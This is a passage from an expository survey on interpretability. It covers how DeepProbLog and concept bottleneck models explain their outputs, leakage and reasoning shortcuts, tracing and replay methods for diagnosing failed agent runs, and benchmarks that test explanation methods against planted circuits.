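This is a contradiction whatever the two conditions are. The medical version uses all four, and its last line adds the claim that they can't all be true together, which isn't in the original text. The sample explanation nevertheless describes a tension between the antibiotic rule and the assumptions behind it, and suggests requiring a confirmatory test. Requiring the test may be sensible, but the contradiction came from the template. Translating the three original rules and giving them to an ordinary solver would have shown that they are consistent.

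## Networks with symbols built into them

In a solver pipeline, the language model writes formulas and a separate program derives the answer. Researchers can also design a system in which a network must express what it finds in an input as named symbols. Fixed rules or a simpler model then compute the answer from those symbols. People can read this last step, but it explains the answer only if the symbols mean what their names suggest.

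### Adding two images of digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language whose facts have probabilities, so that a neural network can supply those probabilities. Their main example takes two images of handwritten digits and returns the sum. It uses one rule, where `:-` means "if":

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.`

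Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. A small network handles `digit` by taking each image and returning a probability for every digit from 0 to 9.

Suppose the network's output for image one is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. For image two, it is 2 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. There are four possible readings:

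| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 then 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3 |
| 2 then 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 3 |
| 1 then 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |
| 2 then 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 4 |

The sum is 3 with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. To compute this, DeepProbLog finds every way the rule could give 3 and runs the network on the images. It writes those ways as a logical formula ("1 and 2, or 2 and 1"), compiles the formula into a circuit, and evaluates the circuit by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

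This derivation is also an explanation. The reading "1 then 2" accounts for 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or 90 percent, of the answer's probability. If the images show a 2 and then a 1, the answer is right, but a reader can see that most of its support came from a wrong reading. The derivation lets a reader answer "what if" questions exactly. For example, if image one were certainly a 2, the probability of 3 would fall to 0.3. But the derivation doesn't explain why the network gave image one a 0.8 probability of being a 1.

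### How the answer trains the network

The training data contain only the sums, so nobody tells the network which digit an image shows. The derivation passes this information back. Let a(1) be the probability that image one shows a 1, and b(2) the probability that image two shows a 2:

P(3) = a(1) × b(2) + a(2) × b(1)

The slope of P(3) is b(2) = 0.7 with respect to a(1), and b(1) = 0.3 with respect to a(2). Backpropagation carries these slopes into the network's weights. With the usual loss, −log P(3), the push on the raw score of each digit is:

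push = digit's share of the derivation − digit's current probability

The push is 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10 for "1" in image one and 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 for "2" in image two. Training thus uses the shares in the explanation as if they were labels. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this explicitly and notes that it gives the standard gradient when inference is exact.

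By the same arithmetic, if the network had started out favoring "2 then 1", the label 3 would have pushed it further toward that wrong reading, and only other training examples could have corrected it.

On this task, DeepProbLog learned faster and more accurately than an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program.

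Some other systems use the rules only as a penalty during training and drop them afterwards, so their answers come with no derivation to read. Marra and colleagues point out that keeping the rules lets people inspect the system's reasoning when it answers.

### Concept bottlenecks

DeepProbLog needs someone to write the rules. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns the second step from data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in sequence:

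concept scores = g(input)

prediction = f(concept scores)

Developers usually train g on examples with labeled concepts. Suppose a model scores a film review 0.9 for "praises the acting" and 0.8 for "finds the plot dull", and f multiplies these scores by 2 and −3 and adds the results. The total is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, so the model classifies the review as negative. If a reader sees that the review never calls the plot dull, she can set that score to 0. The total becomes 1.8 and the prediction changes to positive. Because f receives only the scores, this correction changes the computation that produces the answer, and the reader can calculate its effect in advance.

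Researchers first built these models for classification and only later adapted them to generate text. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several designs. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, which lets them capture different senses of a word. Codebook features limit the network to a fixed set of learned, unlabeled codes, so someone still has to work out what each code means.

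In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a frozen language model predicts from named concepts, and users can correct, add or remove concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with captions. One model writes a caption for an image, and a text classifier predicts the label from the caption.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier bottleneck models had. Its developers aim for millions. Having more concepts should leave out less information, but nobody can check that many names by hand, so some concepts could be mislabeled, as dictionary entries can be. The same paper describes PRISM, a 2026 model that bases each prediction on a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. This links an output to training data without a separate attribution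 method.

*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should choose a language model's concepts as deliberately as they choose its tokens or attention mechanism. It notes that language-model research has only recently begun to do this.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The model might score young people in the team's shirt 0.9 and other young people 0.7. Both scores are correct when rounded to 1, but the classifier can use the difference between the unrounded scores to help predict whether the person is male.

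Leakage therefore doesn't show up as lower accuracy. It also makes corrections unreliable. A user who changes "young" from 0.7 to 1 means that the person is definitely young, but the classifier may treat the higher score as a sign of the team shirt.

One test for leakage is to predict the answer using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the predicted scores for those concepts work better than their true values, the scores leak. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead compares each predicted concept with its true value and counts any extra information about the label as leakage. In one training run per design, leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score is reassuring only if the answer depends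 on the concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the measurements can also be unstable, depending on the classifier used to estimate the information.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the information in the decimals. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, and any bottleneck discards relevant information that the chosen concepts don't cover. Some models therefore let part of the input bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing such a bypass can reduce accuracy substantially. The size of this reduction matters for the explanation because it shows that the named concepts were not the whole basis for the predictions.

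### Right answers from wrong symbols

Systems such as DeepProbLog usually learn from the final answers alone, without concept labels. This makes them prone to reasoning shortcuts, where the answers are right and the rules hold but the symbols have unintended meanings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light:

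stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

Here ∨ means "or". Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should. When it stops only for a pedestrian, its explanation is "red light". This correctly identifies the symbol that triggered the rule, but there is no red light on the street.

More data of the same kind would not help, even if it included every combination of lights and pedestrians, because both meanings of "red light" always lead to the same decision. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. For example, if a new rule allows ambulances to pass red lights in an emergency, the network would let an ambulance drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

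Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A network labels three images of digits, and the only requirement is that the first two labels add up to the third. It can satisfy this by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues avoided this by giving the network the actual sum as a number. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shortcut, where a trivial output satisfies the rules, from the driving case, where the symbols are informative but have the wrong meanings.

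Giving the sums as numbers may still not be enough. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

### When the intended meanings can be recovered

One can count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. A mapping assigns each true combination of concepts to the combination that the network outputs. The number of shortcuts is then:

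shortcuts = mappings that give the right answer on all training data − 1

Suppose an input image shows two bits and the answer is 1 if they differ. The pairs 00 and 11 both give 0, while 01 and 10 both give 1. A network that reads the whole image at once can map each of the four pairs to either pair with the same answer, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings. One is the intended mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

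The number of mappings that always give the right decision grows quickly when many combinations share a decision. In a version of the driving task with green lights, red lights and pedestrians, one of the eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop". With no limits on the network, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 such mappings.

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the kinds of mapping the network can learn. In the digit task, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut for a network that reads each image separately. The first example forces the network to read an image of a 5 as 5, and the other examples then determine 4, 3 and 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in such constraints, as when swapping 1 and 2 leaves every equation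 true. Even if no swap of two values keeps every equation true, a more complicated mapping may.

If the count is zero, a network that fits the data perfectly must have learned the intended meanings, provided three conditions hold. Each input must determine its concepts, the concepts must determine a single answer, and the system must fit the data less well when it hedges between concepts that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last condition because if it splits its probability between a sum of 1 and a sum of 2, for example, neither sum has probability 1.

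This result assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. For networks that read each part of an input separately, Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a low error on answers also limits the error on concepts, as long as repeating different digits gives different answers (4 + 4 and 5 + 5, for example, have different sums). But the limit is loose, because with *k* parts it is proportional to the *k*th root of the answer error. For two digits, a 1 percent error on sums guarantees only that the error on digits is at most on the order of 10 percent, and the constant of proportionality could make this limit higher.

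### Labels, extra tasks and uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts, but this can be expensive. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labeled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong.

A few labels can nevertheless greatly improve the concepts a network learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that classifies each image by its similarity to labeled examples, or prototypes. With one labeled example per concept, the method raised the F1 score of DeepProbLog's concepts from 4 to 96 percent on a digit task and from 25 to 94 percent on a logic task. The method assumes that images of the same concept form clusters, which may not be true of less distinct concepts.

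Marconato and colleagues compiled results for several remedies. In the table, "yes" means that the remedy prevented all shortcuts.

| Remedy | Digit addition | Kandinsky (shape patterns) | CLEVR (scenes of objects) | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prototypes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra tasks | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rebuilding the input from the concepts | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

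Of these, the driving images are the closest to a real application. Researchers had tried four remedies on them, including two that aren't in the table, and none prevented all shortcuts.

An extra task can rule out mappings that the first task allows. Suppose the network must give the sum of two digits and also say whether the first is larger. This rules out the earlier shortcut, which read "3 then 2" as "1 then 4", but still allows another, which reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

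Marconato and colleagues suggest using sums and products instead, and say that this leaves only the intended mapping. That isn't true of their two examples, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves both sums and both products unchanged. A sum and a product determine which two digits are present, but not their order. Requiring the comparison as a third task would solve the problem here, because it supplies the order.

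Sometimes adding a rule can have the same effect. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would help distinguish red lights from pedestrians, if the data include pedestrians at green lights. This approach does not work for addition, however, because its rules are fixed.

Uncertainty estimates can reveal a shortcut, but they don't remove it. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If half of them call a pedestrian a red light and the other half don't, the training data probably allow both readings. The comparison needs no concept labels, and it can help people decide which concepts to label. But the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

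A single network can also express this doubt if it can treat its symbols as dependent on each other. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". The car should stop in both cases, so the probability of stopping is 1. If the network has to give each symbol an independent probability of 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that neither is present, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.75. Training then favors confidence in one reading, even if nothing in the data supports it over the other. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a choice made in particular models, and that DeepProbLog's rules can express dependent symbols.

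### The cost of exact inference

DeepProbLog's explanations are exact because it takes every relevant reading into account. Two images of single digits have 100 possible readings, and two three-digit numbers have a million. Computing probabilities exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

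Circuits can reduce the work by sharing steps. When adding numbers, for example, a circuit could handle one column of digits at a time and pass on the carry. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but that size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In Manhaeve and colleagues' sorting experiment, training took 11 seconds on lists of two numbers and 245 seconds on lists of six.

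Approximation makes larger problems feasible, but some approximations preserve more of the explanation than others. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that search a limited number of readings and return guaranteed bounds, so the explanation is correct though incomplete. In the example above, an algorithm that had examined only "1 then 2" and "1 then 1" would return a lower bound of 0.56 on the probability that the sum is 3. The unexamined readings have a total probability of 0.20, so the upper bound would be 0.76.

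Other methods train a neural network to predict the result of the inference. Repeated questions are then faster to answer, but the network gives no derivation for its prediction, so explaining it exactly would require running the slow computation again. Approximating only during training avoids this problem. According to Marra and colleagues, researchers have used this approach for protein design, with several thousand interacting amino acids in one sample.

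### The case for interpretability by design

In an influential 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so one that cannot replace it must be wrong about some inputs, and users may not know which ones. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as a person's age or number of past convictions.

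The argument is strong for such data, where a short list of rules may be the whole model. It is harder to apply to images and text, because pixels and tokens are not meaningful reasons by themselves. They have to be turned into concepts first, and the systems in this section use an opaque network to do that.

The evidence is mixed on whether hybrid systems are more accurate than purely neural ones. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two on shared benchmarks. A hybrid that learned rules did significantly better at finding relations between entities in one set of documents, and about as well on others. Hybrids were less accurate at checking claims and detecting misleading combinations of images and text, although the rival systems had other advantages, such as more data or newer vision models. They also found that many studies test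 a new method on synthetic or toy tasks designed to suit it, and they consider such tasks unsuitable for comparisons. Success on a toy task such as adding digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on open-ended text.

Adding symbols does not make a system interpretable as a whole. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded the explainability of 191 studies in five classes. They put 74 in the lowest class, 110 in the next, and only seven in the top three. Their standard is strict, and the lowest class includes a system with explicit rules because a network produced the symbols. That grade seems too harsh for the rules, which people can read and check, but it is fair for the system as a whole.

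Marra and colleagues, whose paper grew out of an October 2026 workshop, take a position between these views. They consider such systems interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules. The explanation is then faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't cover how the network arrived at its symbols. They suggest other methods for explaining that, such as tracing circuits inside the network.

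This is the most defensible version of the claim, but its second condition is hard to verify. A system can take a shortcut and still produce a correct answer and a valid derivation, so someone has to compare the symbols with the inputs. In the driving example, a few labeled images of pedestrians at green lights would expose the error. Circuit tracing could then help identify what in the image activated "red light".

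## Explaining agents that use tools over many steps

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to complete a task. At each step, the model reads the text so far and either writes a reply or requests an action, such as a database lookup. The program performs the action with a tool and adds the result to the text for the next call. A run is the full sequence from the user's request to the last step. The failed runs studied in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) averaged 66 steps.

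Most of the methods described so far explain a single model call. In an agent, much of the prompt for a late call is text that the model wrote earlier or that a tool returned, so this text needs explaining too.

### A run with a wrong date

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for compensation because an 80-dollar order came late. The shop refunds 10 percent if an order is at least 3 days late and 25 percent if it is at least 7 days late. It promised this order for May 2 and delivered it on May 12, so the customer should get 20 dollars. But the order database has the wrong promised date.

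| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports that order 417 was late |
| 2 | The agent looks up order 417 |
| 3 | The database returns: 80 dollars, promised May 8, delivered May 12 |
| 4 | The agent looks up the refund policy |
| 5 | The policy tool returns the two percentages |
| 6 | The agent saves a note: 4 days late, 10 percent, 8 dollars |
| 7 | The agent requests a refund of 8 dollars for order 417 |
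| 8 | The payment tool confirms a refund of 8 dollars |
| 9 | The agent tells the customer that it has refunded 8 dollars |

The error enters at step 3, but the customer can't notice it before step 9. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) likewise says that the step where an agent's failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to cause it.

Scoring the words in the prompt for step 9 would probably point to the payment confirmation, which contains the same "8 dollars". That is correct but doesn't explain why the amount was 8 dollars. Many agents also delete old tool results to save space and keep only their notes. The prompt for step 7 would then no longer contain the date May 8, so scoring its words couldn't lead back to that date.

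### What a log proves

The log is good evidence of what happened because the agent program writes it, not the language model. Here it shows that the agent requested a refund of 8 dollars for order 417 and that the payment tool confirmed it. A fuller log also stores the exact prompt for every call. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that also records which steps depend on which, for example that a tool result depends on the call that requested it.

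The log shows that the database returned May 8 as the promised date, but not that the date was correct. It also doesn't show why the agent chose 8 dollars. The log would be the same whether the model copied the figure from its note or calculated it again from the dates. Unlike MYCIN, an agent has no explicit rule for the log to record. If the model writes a reason next to a tool call, the log shows that it wrote the reason, but the reason may be as unfaithful as any other chain of thought.

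Sometimes an agent fails because of something it did not do. In 33 of the failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied, some of the information was in images. In 17 of those, the agent never opened an image, so no step in the log can be identified as the cause.

### Tracing a value back through a run

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply an ordinary attribution method repeatedly. They start from a phrase in the agent's answer and score every earlier sentence. Each earlier step gets the score of its strongest sentence, and the algorithm follows up to three of the highest-scoring steps. What it does next depends on who wrote the step:

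- If a user or the developer wrote it, the trace ends there.
- If a tool returned it, the algorithm jumps to the call that requested it, without computing any scores.
- If the model wrote it, the algorithm scores everything before that step and continues backward.

It then removes every link that scores below 85 percent of the strongest link at the same step. Suppose the note at step 6 has link scores of 0.10 for the order record, 0.09 for the policy and 0.04 for the customer's message. The cutoff is 0.085, so it removes the link to the message.

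In the refund example, the trace would lead from the reply to the confirmation, the refund request and the note, and then to the order record and the policy. This narrows the search to two tool results. The trace would not show that the promised date is wrong, so someone would still have to check it against another source.

In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, an airline agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single attribution pass gave the highest score to the result of the cancellation tool, which didn't mention insurance. The recursive trace instead led back to an earlier step where the agent had decided that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health reason and the insurance entry in the booking.

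The team tested the method on two sets of conversations with tool calls, ConFETTI and TAU-bench. TAU-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Link F1 measures agreement with a reference graph showing which steps depend on others. Source recall is the share of original sources that the method found. The figures are averages over four small open models.

| Scoring method | ConFETTI, link F1 | ConFETTI, source recall | TAU-bench, link F1 | TAU-bench, source recall |
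|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one pass | 38.4 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| One pass plus jumps from tool results to calls | 56.7 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Attention, recursive | 70.3 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 86.9 |
| Text similarity, one pass | 26.7 | 58.5 | 10.3 | 39.8 |
| Text similarity, recursive | 37.4 | 80.7 | 14.7 | 76.5 |

Recursion also helped when ContextCite, which deletes sources to measure their effect, scored the sentences. Link F1 on TAU-bench rose from 17.1 to 48.6.

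Text similarity compares sentences without looking inside any model, and it still found about three quarters of the original sources on TAU-bench. High source recall therefore shows that a method can find where information came from, but not that the agent's model used it. The reference graphs have a similar limit, because other language models produced them by reading the conversations. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 graphs from the first round and accepted 95, some with minor issues. Tang and colleagues state that their scores measure agreement with these graphs, not with the model's internal causes.

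GPT-4.1 wrote the TAU-bench conversations, but the attention weights also came from a different model. To check whether this mattered, the team had two of the open models write the agent's steps. The models reproduced only 44 to 51 percent of the tool calls, so the check covers fewer and mostly simpler cases. Recursion still helped in these cases, raising link F1 on TAU-bench from 32.1 to 58.7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

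The results on wrong answers may be the most useful to an investigator. When the traced phrase was an error, the F1 score for finding its source rose from 0.16 with a single attention pass to 0.66 with recursion. In one of these cases, a user asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel, and the agent canceled the flight anyway. The correct trace leads to the original request, which the agent followed instead of the correction.

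### Replaying a run with one step changed

A trace suggests a cause, and a replay can test it. In the refund example, one would restore the run to step 3, change the promised date to May 2 and let the agent continue. A control is also needed, in which the agent continues from the same point with the original date, because it might correct itself by chance:

effect = success rate with the changed step − success rate with the original step

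If the agent refunds 20 dollars in 9 of 10 continuations with the correct date and in 1 of 10 with the wrong date, the effect of correcting the date is 80 percentage points. But changing the request at step 7 to 20 dollars would also fix the refund. A successful repair therefore shows that a step could still change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the error began there.

Canale and Soulis use this test to grade diagnoses. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, which the program can restore exactly. A second model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes a replacement action. The original agent then continues five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models had an average effect of 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.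 Five of the failures were never repaired by any model's proposal.

In a 44-step run, the agent's final email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Two others made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none in the control. Both repairs helped, so the failure may not have a single cause.

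Most earlier benchmarks instead compare a diagnosis with a step that a person or model labeled as the mistake. These labels can be easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 88 percent of the time on one part of TAU-bench and 96 percent on another. On a different benchmark, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that picking the last step that contains any reasoning identifies the error 99.7 percent of the time. Choosing the last step works much less well when the score comes from a replay. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to always change the last step, the model's average effect fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

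### Random sampling in replays

Agents sample their tokens, so two continuations from the same point can differ. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded without any correction. Without a control, researchers would attribute these successes to the diagnosis.

The 44-step run shows how this affects a single case. With the original email in place at step 43, one of five continuations succeeded. With the original action at step 42, the agent had to write the email again, and three of five succeeded, so the email may have been bad partly by chance. Five continuations from each step are too few to be sure. If the two starting points were equally good and produced four successes in total, at least three of the four would still come from step 42 about a quarter of the time.

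A replay can also resample one of the agent's decisions instead of substituting a chosen one. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this resamples all later decisions too. Suppose a run failed because the agent picked the wrong tool at step 5, which it does half of the time, and no other decision matters. Restarting from step 2 or step 5 succeeds half of the time, because the agent picks the tool again, while restarting from step 6 always fails. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, which is step 5 in this example.

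This rule would miss the cause in the refund example, because the agent would read the same wrong date however often it resampled its decisions. Finding the cause requires changing the tool result. Shah's system can change a tool result, an action, the message history or the model itself. It also estimates Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes together. Shah validated these methods only on artificial runs with planted causes.

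Shah notes that a hosted model set to always choose its most likely token can still give different answers because of how its servers group requests and round numbers. Another way to control randomness is to save the random numbers used in sampling and reuse them in the replay. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that this works only with a particular sampling method, and proposes treating the model's choices as truly random instead. A replay then estimates how often a change would have helped, not what would have happened on that one occasion.

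Averaging over more continuations reduces this noise, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that it cannot generally remove a systematic shift. For example, if the shop has corrected its database since the original run, every continuation that looks up the order again will get a different result from the original. Calling real tools again can also do harm, such as paying a customer twice, so Shah used simulated tools.

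An agent's run also diverges quickly from the original after a change. In a test with web agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that the agent had chosen and let it continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28 percent of the time, and the word overlap between the runs' web pages had fallen to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activation patching is therefore hard to extend beyond a single model call, since it makes little sense to copy activations from one run into the other once their situations no longer match.

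### Attribution compared with trace-based diagnosis

In *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared attribution with trace-based diagnosis, in which a judge reads the log of a run and marks what went wrong. They conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose agent failures.

For attribution, they trained two simple classifiers to tell whether a job advertisement was for an IT position. They measured stability by changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the ranking of important words stayed the same. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

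For diagnosis, GPT-5 checked the log of each agent run on two benchmarks for six kinds of problem, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The table shows how often it found these problems on the 50 airline tasks of TAU-bench.

| Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tracking of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 2.7 |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 1.6 |
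| Actions that don't fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 1.5 |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 1.0 |
| Poor choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.9 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.7 |

Inconsistent state tracking means the agent's information about the task no longer matches its surroundings, for example because it still relies on an outdated booking. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for runs without it.

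The ratio of 2.7 is imprecise because it is based on few runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 6.3. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The study also examined six problems on each of two benchmarks, which makes one large ratio more likely to appear by chance. On the second benchmark, AssistantBench, the ratio was 0.9, but only two runs there succeeded, too few for a reliable estimate. A difficult task could also cause both the inconsistency and the failure, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational.

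The study's evidence about attribution is weaker still. A stable method isn't necessarily faithful, since it can give the same wrong ranking every time. More importantly, the team never applied attribution to the language model that ran the agent. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no answers from GPT-5, trained a logistic regression to predict success from those answers, and applied SHAP to that surrogate model. The six answers contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have used them to find the step that failed.

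The experiment shows that ranking problems across many runs is different from explaining one run, but it can't support the general claim that attribution fails on agents. Tang and colleagues' results are better evidence that a single attribution pass is not enough, and they suggest that repeated passes recover much of what it misses. A fairer comparison would plant a known fault in each run, give both methods the same logs, and use replays to check the steps each method identifies.

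### What a record of a run should contain

Several proposals go beyond an ordinary log. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations cover which tools an agent used, how it used them and how their results affected its behavior. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adds plans, changes to memory and the signals agents send each other. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls for verifiable logs in safety-critical settings.

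Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing an explanation, its supporting evidence and signs of its reliability. In the refund example, the explanation would be that the agent refunded 8 dollars because it read a promised date of May 8. The evidence would include the database result, the note and the refund request. The reliability check could be the replay in which the correct date changed the outcome in most continuations. The packet may also use a model's judgment as its check, but this would be much weaker, because the model could infer the same plausible explanation from the log without testing it.

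According to Shah, replaying a run requires a record of everything the model saw at each step, including the descriptions of its tools, and of every input that could vary. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis rerun the recorded actions and confirm that every tool result is identical to the original. Developers can rarely reproduce a live database's results afterwards, so they would have to save its state during the run.

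Such a complete record would also hold customers' messages and account data. Tang and colleagues recommend controlling who can see these traces and limiting how long developers keep them, but deleting them early prevents later replays.

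## Whether explanations pass tests with known answers and help people

The true explanation of an ordinary model's output is unknown, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect. For example, researchers delete the words that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They can test a method more directly by training a known fault or circuit into a model and checking whether the method finds it. They can also compare very different methods this way, since a list of features and a written description can both lead an investigator to the fault.

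### Known circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the "Mary and John" task with a circuit they had chosen, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside a network. Each method scores every connection in the network. The method's AUROC is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

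For ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown, the benchmark keeps only the top-ranked connections and takes the values of all the others from a contrasting prompt. It calculates the same recovery score as in activation patching, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes and averages the scores' distances from 1, so 0 is the best result.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance |
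|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimate with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching, which measures the exact effect of each connection, did best on GPT-2 but worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without changing anything, did fairly well on the known circuit but barely beat random scores on Qwen. A method's success on this one planted circuit is therefore a poor guide to its success elsewhere. A small distance on GPT-2 also doesn't prove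 that a method found the true circuit, since very different circuits can do the same task there.

The benchmark's other part uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can locate a variable from a hypothesized program. One variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For this variable in Gemma-2-2B, distributed alignment search averaged 77 percent accuracy across layers, compared with 63 percent for selected neurons, 51 percent for selected sparse autoencoder entries and 44 percent for swapping the whole activation. This ranking is unsurprising because only distributed alignment search learns its directions from the program. All methods did poorly at finding the carried 1 in addition problems.

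*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later scored substantially higher on this part of the benchmark. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, because a flexible enough map can perform the computation itself rather than find it in the model. This part also excludes every example the model answered wrongly, so it doesn't test whether a method explains the model's errors.

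### The hidden-objective game

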